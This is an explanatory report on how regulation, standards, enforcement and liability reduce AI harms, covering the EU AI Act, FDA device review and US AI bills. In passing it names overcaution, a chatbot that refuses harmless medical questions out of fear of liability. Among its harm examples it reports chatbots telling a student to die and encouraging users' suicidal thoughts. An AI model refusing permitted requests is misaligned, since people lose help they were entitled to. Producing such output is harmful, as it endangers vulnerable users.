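# How regulation, professional training and enforcement reduce the harms of AI systems

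## AI harms and the ways institutions can reduce them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that infers from data how to produce a prediction, a recommendation, a decision, or a piece of text or video. Employers use such systems to rank job applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and carmakers use them to steer vehicles. Some of these uses cause harm, including lost jobs, missed diagnoses, injuries and deaths. Legislatures, regulators, courts, professional bodies and employers can make these harms rarer, mostly with methods that are older than AI and that societies already apply to medicines, factories and cars. People who rely on these methods expect institutions to reduce the harms of AI step by step, whereas a more pessimistic school regards advanced AI as an existential risk that will probably destroy humanity unless governments halt its development.

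*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the risks of AI from its harms. A risk is the probability that something bad happens, and a harm is a setback that someone has suffered. Databases of AI failures count incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment (quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026).

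### How the harms arise

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, sorts AI harms by subject: disinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, economic loss, security threats and psychological harm. Sorting them by cause is more useful for prevention, because the cause often shows who could have prevented the harm. Four causes account for most cases, and many cases involve more than one.

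The most straightforward way an AI system causes harm is by producing false, biased or dangerous output in ordinary use. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) include this incident among 9,001 they collected from public databases.

Misplaced human trust turns an AI system's error into an injury because nobody checks the output. Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI advice, under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. A lawyer who files a chatbot's invented citations over-relies on it. A person in crisis who treats a chatbot as a counsellor may do the same, with graver results. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports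 two suicides from 2024 in one database that matched a search for conversations in which a user sought support over suicidal thoughts and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. The chatbot's output was also faulty, so these deaths belong under both faulty output and misplaced trust. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) lists over-reliance, or a design that misleadingly imitates a human, as the main failure in 146 of 1,331 incidents involving children.

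People can use AI systems to harm others even when the systems work properly. In March 2025 the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke out about fraudsters who used deepfakes, AI-generated videos of his likeness, to persuade fans that they were in a private relationship with him. Some of the fans, mostly older women, sent money. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) excludes such scams from its definition of over-reliance because the victims do not know that they are dealing with an AI system.

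AI systems can also harm people who never chose to use them. Allmendinger and colleagues report that changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The outlets had not bought the system and could not switch it off. The same is true of pedestrians near a driverless car and job applicants whose CVs an employer feeds to a ranking tool. Market pressure does little to protect these people because they are not the customers.

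### Who can act, and when

The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. A deployer uses the system in its own work, as a hospital does with diagnostic software. Some companies do both. People who use a chatbot privately don't fall into either category. The Act also covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. Its heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, which are used where errors can seriously affect safety or rights, such as in hiring, credit or medical devices.

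One legal principle for dividing responsibility among these parties is to place it on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. Curl and Rozenshtein show that it can be hard to agree on who that is. If a chatbot gives plausible but false medical advice and a user follows it, the developer could have trained the model to be more careful, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. They tentatively conclude that developers and deployers are best placed to prevent unpredictable failures, while the user may be best placed to prevent deliberate misuse.

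Institutions can act ex ante, before harm occurs, or ex post, after it. The main levers are these eight:

- Binding rules oblige providers and deployers to take certain steps, such as testing a system before sale.
- Technical standards translate broad duties into specific engineering and management practice, which a certifier can check.
- Audits examine how a system performs, for instance whether it favours men over women, and may put the results before the public.
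- Training gives users AI literacy, the knowledge and skill to use these systems sensibly and judge their output.
- Public enforcement means that a regulator detects violations, investigates them and imposes penalties.
- Civil liability lets injured people claim damages from those responsible.
- Professional discipline allows courts and licensing bodies to punish lawyers, doctors and others who use AI carelessly.
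- Incident reporting collects failures so that other organisations can avoid repeating them.

Fines, damages and discipline come after a violation, but much of their value is in deterring violations. A firm that expects to lose more from a violation than it gains has a reason not to commit one.

Neither regulating AI before harm occurs nor acting afterwards is better in general. Acting early matters most when the harm cannot be undone, as with a death, or happens too fast for a remedy, as with a deepfake released days before an election. But rules written in advance require lawmakers to predict harms, and for a technology with so many uses they may easily forbid too much. Acting afterwards lets a legal system learn from real failures, but people are harmed in the meantime. Under advance rules, providers pay for compliance first and usually pass the cost to customers. Curl and Rozenshtein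 point out that when the law acts afterwards, victims bear the loss until a slow legal process compensates them, if it ever does. This works badly for people who cannot afford a lawyer or who each lose too little to sue over.

### The chain from a rule to less harm

US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. How much harm any of those laws removes depends on a chain of events that Bennear and Coglianese (2004), in *Evaluating Environmental Policies*, describe for pollution law: a government adopts and enforces a policy, the policy changes what firms or people do, and the changed behaviour improves the outcome that prompted the policy. For AI, this means that a rule has to cover the uses that cause the harm, it has to change conduct in those uses, and the conduct it demands has to work. A simple formula, offered only as an illustration, puts the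 three conditions together:

share of harm removed = coverage × rise in compliance × efficacy

Coverage is the share of harm that comes from uses within the rule's scope. Compliance means doing what the rule requires, and the formula counts only the increase the rule causes. Efficacy is the fraction of harm that the required measure prevents when someone carries it out.

Suppose that AI tools cause 1,000 injuries a year and that no firm yet takes a certain precaution. A new rule covers the tools behind 800 of the injuries. Firms responsible for 30% of those 800, or 240, start to take the precaution, which halves the injuries their tools cause. The rule therefore prevents 120 injuries a year, or 12% of the total (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12). A legislator who assumed that every covered firm would take the precaution might have expected 40%.

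The middle term is a rise and not a level because firms that would have taken the precaution anyway owe nothing to the rule. If 70% comply and 60% would have done so regardless, the rise is 0.1. (The product is exact only when compliance starts from zero. If it went from 40% to 70% in otherwise similar firms, the same rule would remove 15% of the remaining harm, since that harm would already lie more heavily with the firms that took no precaution.)

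Because the terms are multiplied, one low value keeps the result low even when the others are high. A rule with coverage of 0.9 and a rise in compliance of 0.9 removes only about 4% of the harm if it requires a warning label that prevents 5% of injuries. The formula also shows roughly where more effort would help most. In the 12% example, extending the rule to every tool would raise the result to 15%, a perfect precaution would raise it to 24%, and full compliance would raise it to 40%. In that case, money should probably go to inspectors before it goes to a broader legal definition.

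Health researchers reason similarly. *Effective Coverage* measures a health system by the share of the possible health gain that the population receives. The measure combines people's need for a service, their use of it and its quality, because a clinic visit does no good if the treatment is poor. The *Equity-oriented toolkit for health technology assessment and knowledge translation* lists efficacy, compliance by health workers and coverage among the factors that determine how well a treatment works outside a trial.

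The formula assumes that its three terms are independent, but the firms that comply most readily may be careful ones whose tools did little damage to begin with. It leaves out switching between providers. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where new firms can enter a market easily, rules that bind only established companies may push activity towards less scrupulous providers, and some of the harm then moves instead of disappearing. The formula also omits lost benefits, which could leave people worse off even if a rule removes 12% of the harm. An employer that abandons a biased hiring tool goes back to human recruiters, who have biases of their own, and loses the tool's speed and possibly some accuracy. A chatbot whose maker fears liability may refuse to answer harmless medical questions.

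### How to tell whether a rule works

Coglianese (2023) argues in *Evaluating Regulatory Performance* that the best indicator of a rule's performance is almost always the problem the rule was meant to solve, and that studies should imitate laboratory experiments as closely as they can. An essay in The Regulatory Review ranks randomised experiments first, then observational studies that use statistics to isolate a rule's effect, then qualitative work such as matched case studies.

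In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the measure, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by luck. Governments can seldom choose at random which firms a law binds, but they can choose at random which firms to inspect, as California's workplace safety agency did. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 18%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Random selection matters because inspectors often choose firms with complaints or bad records, which makes inspected workplaces look dangerous even if inspections reduce injuries. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns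 that ordinary comparison-group studies of inspections can be highly inaccurate even after statistical adjustment. The Californian result is unusually good evidence because it measures injuries directly, but it concerns workplace safety and applies to AI only by analogy.

When a rule can't be assigned by lottery, researchers can compare how a regulated group and an unregulated group change over the same period. If complaints fall from 100 to 80 among regulated firms and from 100 to 85 among the rest, the rule may account for 5 of the 20. This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, and often they would not have. US counties that failed the federal standard for sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant, came under stricter regulation, and their pollution then fell faster than in other counties. Bennear and Coglianese report that when the economist Michael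 Greenstone accounted for other local factors, the effect of the stricter regulation shrank to a small decrease that was generally not statistically significant.

Counts of compliance, such as the number of employers that publish a required audit, are easier to gather. They help estimate the middle term of the formula only if someone knows what firms did before the rule, and they cannot show that anyone is safer. Case studies trace how one institution's action led to one firm's response. For example, Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Allmendinger and colleagues list the recall among the changes that followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press. This sequence makes it plausible that such pressure changes conduct, but it gives no estimate of how many collisions the recall prevented.

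Much writing on AI regulation does not assess whether the rules work. Sloane and Wüllhorst's *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation* analysed 129 laws and proposals from Europe, the United States and Canada and found six recurring transparency measures, including audits, disclosures and human review, but it expressly did not assess whether they work. Governments often do not prepare to assess this either. Fewer than half of OECD member countries build benchmarks and performance indicators into new rules, according to the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness*.

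### Why harm rates are hard to measure

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that human editors review, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count depends on how much people use AI, how often a use does harm, and how likely anyone is to report it. Harm per use could therefore have fallen even though the count rose. For example, it would have fallen by about 22% if use had doubled over that year and the reported share had stayed the same.

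Nobody outside the companies can properly calculate how often AI systems cause harm per use, because the number of uses is rarely public. Vehicle regulators can divide crashes by miles driven, but most AI systems have no comparable measure of use, and researchers seldom know how many people a system reaches or how many decisions it makes.

Companies also report few AI incidents themselves. Of 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to companies' filings with the US securities regulator, the companies had disclosed 33 (1.7%) in those filings. Incident databases therefore depend largely on the press, so they are more likely to include sudden, dramatic events in English-speaking countries than slow or diffuse harm. For example, a rejected applicant who never learns that software ranked her cannot tell a journalist about it.

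Definitions also affect the totals. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they counted 2 cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The 2025 figure came from only twelve entries, but three of them were composites, which can each represent a great many people. One composite was based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users.

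Rowe and colleagues used a language model to filter 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it flagged 575,000 as being about AI harms. These included some harms that expert lists tend to omit, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, and some of the posts express fears about AI rather than describe events. In a check of 100 posts, about three in ten of those the model had flagged did not describe an AI harm.

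Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends in harm and in use, because a constant bias then largely cancels out. They advise against publishing an estimate when experts' plausible estimates differ by more than a factor of 100.

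## Binding rules: who must do what before an AI system is used

Legislators have written rules for AI without reliable data on how often it causes harm. Some rules ban a use outright, some allow a use but impose more duties the more damage it could do, and some keep a product off the market until a regulator has cleared it. The EU AI Act combines bans with duties that scale with risk, while US medical device law relies on clearance before sale.

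### What the EU forbids

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Systems at the top level are banned, and high-risk systems, at the second level, carry the heavy duties described below. Systems at the third level mainly carry disclosure duties, such as telling a chatbot's users that they are talking to a machine. Most software falls into the bottom level, which carries almost no duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025.

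The ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers "nudifiers" (AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent) and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts this as one practice, but the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) counts two new bans. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the ban was not in the Commission's original proposal, and the European Parliament added it during negotiations.

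The recitals, or official reasons, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain the scope of the new ban. A provider breaks it by marketing a system intended to make the banned material, or a general image generator from which people can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain that material because the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Such measures could include refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the forbidden purpose, so an advertising agency that makes lawful pictures with a poorly protected generator does not break it.

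The EU rule is a true ban on an app sold to undress photographs of classmates, and a regulator needs to prove little beyond the app's purpose. For a general image generator, it works more like a duty of care, and providers and regulators will argue about which safeguards are adequate. Most bans on technology with several uses probably end up this way. Firms can design around a narrow definition of what is banned, while a broad definition requires exceptions for legitimate uses, such as the EU's exceptions for medical imaging and for testing a system's safeguards.

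### A CV-screening tool under the AI Act

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows recruiters the highest scorers. A supermarket chain buys it to handle 20,000 applications a year.

The tool's purpose makes it high-risk, however simple its technology. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in fields such as education, credit, policing and employment, and the employment entry includes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a minor task, such as converting CVs into a uniform layout. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as likely performance at work. Tools that score applicants do this, so they remain high-risk.

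The company would be banned from using a video module that infers applicants' enthusiasm from their faces. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices apply the workplace ban on emotion recognition to recruitment.

#### What the provider must do

The software company has to run a risk management process for as long as the tool is on the market. The company must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are in normal use and foreseeable misuse, address them, and test the result against thresholds set beforehand. For example, it might find that the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which would hurt women who have taken maternity leave. It could then remove the feature, retrain the model and compare men's and women's scores again. The company also has to feed data from actual use back into the process.

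The company must train and test the tool on data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. It also has to consider where and on whom customers will use the tool, because a model trained on the past hires of German engineering firms may do badly with Portuguese shop assistants. The company must look for biases and correct them, which can require information on ethnicity or health that EU data protection law normally restricts. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose where strictly necessary, and the 2026 amendment extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems. Lewis Silkin notes that the Commission had wanted to require only that the processing be necessary, but Parliament and the member states rejected this looser test.

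The company must also document how it designed, trained and tested the tool, and keep this technical documentation for ten years. The tool must log events automatically so that someone investigating a complaint can reconstruct what happened. The remaining duties concern accuracy, cybersecurity, instructions for customers and a design that lets a person oversee the tool.

Before a system is sold, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets all these requirements. Providers of hiring tools carry out this assessment themselves, and no outside body has to see the model or the data. The provider signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, and registers the tool in an EU database. An authority can demand the documents later, but most tools will probably reach employers before any official has checked them.

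#### What the employer must do

The supermarket chain, as deployer, has to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. It must make sure that any input data it controls suits the purpose. It must keep the logs for at least six months, monitor the tool, stop using it if it appears to pose a serious risk, and report the problem to the provider. It also has to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them, because some would otherwise never learn that software had ranked them. An applicant whom the decision significantly affects can ask for an explanation of the tool's role.

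An employer can also become a provider without intending to. If the chain's recruiters use an ordinary office chatbot to rank applicants, they give it a high-risk purpose, and the Act can then place the provider's duties on the chain. Few employers are equipped to document the training data of somebody else's model. This may be where ordinary office practice will fall furthest short of the law.

#### The fundamental rights impact assessment

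Some deployers must write a further document before they first use a high-risk system. The fundamental rights impact assessment describes:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms those people could suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

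The deployer then notifies the national authority of the results, but does not have to wait for approval.

The duty falls on public bodies, on private companies that provide public services, and on firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Our supermarket chain is therefore exempt. A public hospital that bought the same tool to recruit nurses would have to write the assessment, even though a biased score harms a rejected cashier as much as a rejected nurse. Lawmakers wanted to spare ordinary businesses the paperwork, but as a result the duty covers less of private hiring, where most people look for work.

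Such an assessment reduces harm only if someone changes a decision because of it. A hospital that writes one after signing the contract has little reason to find serious problems. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so no study can measure their effect on compliance or harm.

### The delay to the high-risk duties

The high-risk duties were due to start for tools like the CV screener on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. The Commission had proposed it on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify EU digital law (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The timetable is now as follows.

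| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by newly marketed systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on nudifiers and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material; marking by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
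| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and credit (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for systems intended for use by public authorities |

The Omnibus gives two reasons for the delay. The technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies meant to supervise providers. The recitals conclude that this made compliance more burdensome than expected. The argument has some force, because a provider who must use "sufficiently representative" data, but has no standard that defines the phrase and no authority to ask, may spend a great deal on lawyers and still misinterpret the requirement.

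Opponents objected to both the delay and the direction of the change. In November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions signed an open letter against the wider package, which they regarded as a historic rollback of digital rights. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities worried about postponing core protections while AI was developing quickly, and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. The delay also weakens the incentive to prepare on time, because companies that did so spent money that their slower competitors saved, and the next deadline may now look negotiable too.

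For the supermarket chain, a sixteen-month delay means that roughly 27,000 more people apply for jobs without the Act's high-risk protections, although EU discrimination and data protection law still covers them. The exemption for existing products could matter more. Orrick explains that a listed high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A company that launches its CV screener in November 2027 and makes no substantial changes could sell it to private employers for years without meeting those requirements. Hiring software usually changes often, so many products may soon lose the exemption, but it still gives providers a reason not to improve an old model.

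The amendment also narrowed the Act in other ways. It moved AI in machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules and into the machinery law. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger people. The amendment also replaced the duty to ensure staff's AI literacy with a softer duty to support it. Lewis Silkin stresses that the main high-risk requirements are otherwise unchanged and take a long time to prepare for.

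### Approval before sale: medical devices in the United States

A company that wants to sell AI software for reading scans in the United States generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. How much it has to prove depends on the route:

- Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. The company must show that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.
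- De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The company shows that general and special controls, such as specified tests and labelling, are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective.
- 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law, is for devices "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The company compares its product with that older device and often needs no clinical trial.

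More than nine in ten authorised AI devices were authorised through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an older one. The older device may itself have been authorised by comparison with a still older one, so a long chain of products can rest on little clinical evidence. The route was designed for incremental changes to hardware, but two programs with the same purpose and similar accuracy on test images can still fail on different patients.

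*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, accounting for 109 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many of the faults could have been found before the devices were sold. Most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical validation, meaning tests of their performance on real patients or their data.

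Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm, though. In US device law, they include corrections, and a software recall can be an update that hospitals install overnight. People also have more opportunities to notice faults in widely used devices from large manufacturers. Lee and colleagues found that publicly listed companies made about half of the devices but accounted for over 90% of the recalls, which may reflect heavier use, better reporting, pressure to launch quickly, or a combination of these.

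Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of 691 devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Almost half of the summaries did not report the study design, and 95.5% gave no patient demographics. Six devices had data from randomised trials, and three had data on patients' health outcomes. The researchers also found 489 reports of adverse events: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These are minimum figures, because doctors and hospitals do not report every event. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, found no published clinical validation data for 226 of 521 devices.

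None of these studies compares AI devices that went through review with similar ones that did not, so they don't measure how much harm FDA review prevents. They do show that how well an approval rule works depends on the evidence the regulator requires. Coverage and compliance are high because selling an unauthorised device is illegal and manufacturers have a lot to lose. But if the regulator accepts similarity to an older product as evidence, the review will still miss failures that only a test on patients would reveal.

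Requiring trials for every medical AI program would also harm patients, because it would delay useful programs, such as one that detects strokes sooner, and small manufacturers may never start a trial. The FDA has tried to reduce one source of delay with "predetermined change control plans". A manufacturer describes in advance how it will update its algorithm and test each update. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. This suits software that improves after sale better than a single decision does, provided that somebody checks that the manufacturer keeps to the plan.

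### The United States: state laws and a divided Congress

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. As of December 2026, binding rules specific to AI come mostly from the states, and they fall into two largely unrelated groups.

One group of rules covers decisions about people. In California, civil rights regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's ban on employment discrimination to automated decision systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell applicants and staff about its use. Colorado's legislature went further in 2024, passing a broad law that required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care. Industry objected strongly, and legislators postponed the February 2026 start date before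 any of the duties had applied. Europe similarly postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

The other group concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. It does not require a licence, and it largely leaves developers to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. New York has enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act.

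#### The dispute over pre-emption

Congress can override, or "pre-empt", state laws. Supporters of pre-emption argue that a company cannot sensibly build one product to meet fifty sets of rules, and that small firms suffer most from trying. Opponents reply that Congress has passed no comparable protection, so pre-emption would remove existing rules and might never replace them.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration kept pressing to limit those laws. The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists a December 2025 executive order on a national policy framework and a set of legislative recommendations in March 2026, and reports that states continued to legislate. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed the courts or Congress to override one.

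Several drafts in 2026 offered federal safety rules in exchange for pre-empting state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a proposal by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. One safety group criticised the proposal as too weak on the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have placed a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Two days after that report, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum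 that states could exceed with their own laws.

The details of a federal text can matter as much as the principle. The think tank FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared one draft, the Great American AI Act, with the California and New York laws. The draft was narrower in that it applied only to developers with gross revenue above $50 million, whereas the state laws use a revenue test only to pick out "large" developers for extra duties. It was broader in that it did not require a catastrophe to arise from a single incident, or actual harm to occur before an event counted as a critical safety incident. Replacing the state laws with this draft would therefore have had mixed effects.

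#### The three proposals in Congress

By early December the politics had shifted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals on frontier AI. None would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
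| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Central requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Government safety standards, which apply before internal use as well as release |
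| Backing | Democratic; Obernolte has left the bill | Democratic | Bipartisan, with one Republican |

The FRONTIER Act's history shows how far opinion on state AI rules moved. When Obernolte and fellow Republican Scott Franklin presented the original version in July, they promised uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in force. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs likewise describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

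Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which could in effect prohibit fully automated AI development. Its weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would receive emergency powers almost at once. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028. The bill is still a discussion draft, and none of the three proposals is law.

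The MONITOR Act would subject frontier models to something like the FDA's premarket approval, but general-purpose models are harder to test than most medical devices. A program that looks for tumours has one intended use, and reviewers can test it on scans with known answers. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know what customers will build with it. Reviewers could test for a few severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which is roughly what these bills propose, but they could not clear a model as safe for hiring, therapy and legal research all at once.

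For the same reason, the bills would do little about most of the harms described in the previous section. For example, they would not cover a CV screener built on a small, cheap model. If Congress passed a law on frontier models that also pre-empted all state AI laws, a job applicant in California could lose state protections without gaining any federal ones that apply to her application.

### What rules cost

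When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a provider would spend €6,000–7,000 to make an average high-risk system worth about €170,000 comply, and possibly another €3,000–7,500 on verification. It expected deployers to spend €5,000–8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission wanted the law, and it made these forecasts before anyone had tried to comply. The best evidence about actual costs comes from an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and also places broad duties on many firms.

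The GDPR seems to have hurt the app market badly. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and that launches of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but nobody can predict which new apps will become popular, so a drop in launches also removes some future successes. Using an economic model, the researchers estimate that, in the long run, consumers lose about a third of the value they get from apps. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, so it is weaker evidence than the observed exits and launches.

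Across the wider economy, the measured effects are smaller. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared firms that were more and less exposed to the European market and found that the GDPR reduced exposed firms' profits by about 8% and their sales by about 2%. Small technology companies bore much of the loss, while the largest showed no significant loss. If the AI Act works the same way, it may protect the market position of big providers, who can spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of customers. The Omnibus has lighter rules for small and medium-sized firms because of this concern.

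Defenders of regulation reply that such studies count the losses from regulation but not the benefits. Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, found that EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable US firms two years after the GDPR began. An economist can record that as a lost input to production, but it is also a sign of success for a law meant to stop firms from hoarding personal data. Some of the apps that disappeared may have relied on data that their users would not knowingly have handed over. Janssen and colleagues did not try to value the privacy gained.

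Avoided harm is hard to count, but it can be estimated. The French data protection authority, CNIL, estimated in 2025 that the GDPR's duty to tell people about data breaches had prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion of losses from identity theft across the EU. Estimates for air pollution are much fuller. In 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the benefits of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments at about $2 trillion for the year 2020, against costs of about $65 billion. The agency could calculate this because decades of research link a given amount of pollution to a given number of early deaths. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many people a given amount of bias in hiring software keeps out of work.

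Without one, a legislator can at most ask how much harm a rule would have to prevent to pay for itself. Suppose that the provider's duties add €10,000 a year to the cost of the supermarket chain's CV screener, and that a wrongful rejection costs an applicant €5,000 in lost wages. The duties then break even if they prevent only two such losses among 20,000 applicants. This calculation makes the rule look better than it is, because correcting a biased ranking often moves a job from one applicant to another instead of creating one, and because the calculation leaves out the tools that nobody builds once the rule exists.

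## Technical standards, certification and voluntary commitments

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. Neither a company that sells CV-screening software nor an inspector can tell from those words whether the tool is accurate enough. Technical standards fill such gaps, as Pouget explains in *Standard Setting*. A standard is a document, usually written by a committee of experts, that describes how to do or test something in enough detail for two people to check the same product and reach the same answer. Companies can usually choose whether to follow a standard, though a law or a large customer may give them strong reasons to.

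### From "appropriate accuracy" to a test

To write a standard for a CV screener, drafters must first choose what to measure, since "accuracy" could mean several things. They might choose the share of qualified applicants whom the tool shortlists, with experienced recruiters deciding beforehand who is qualified. They then specify the test data, for instance 1,000 CVs that the provider did not use in training and that resemble the customer's real applicants. They set a pass mark, say 80%, and list what the provider must record so that an inspector can repeat the test.

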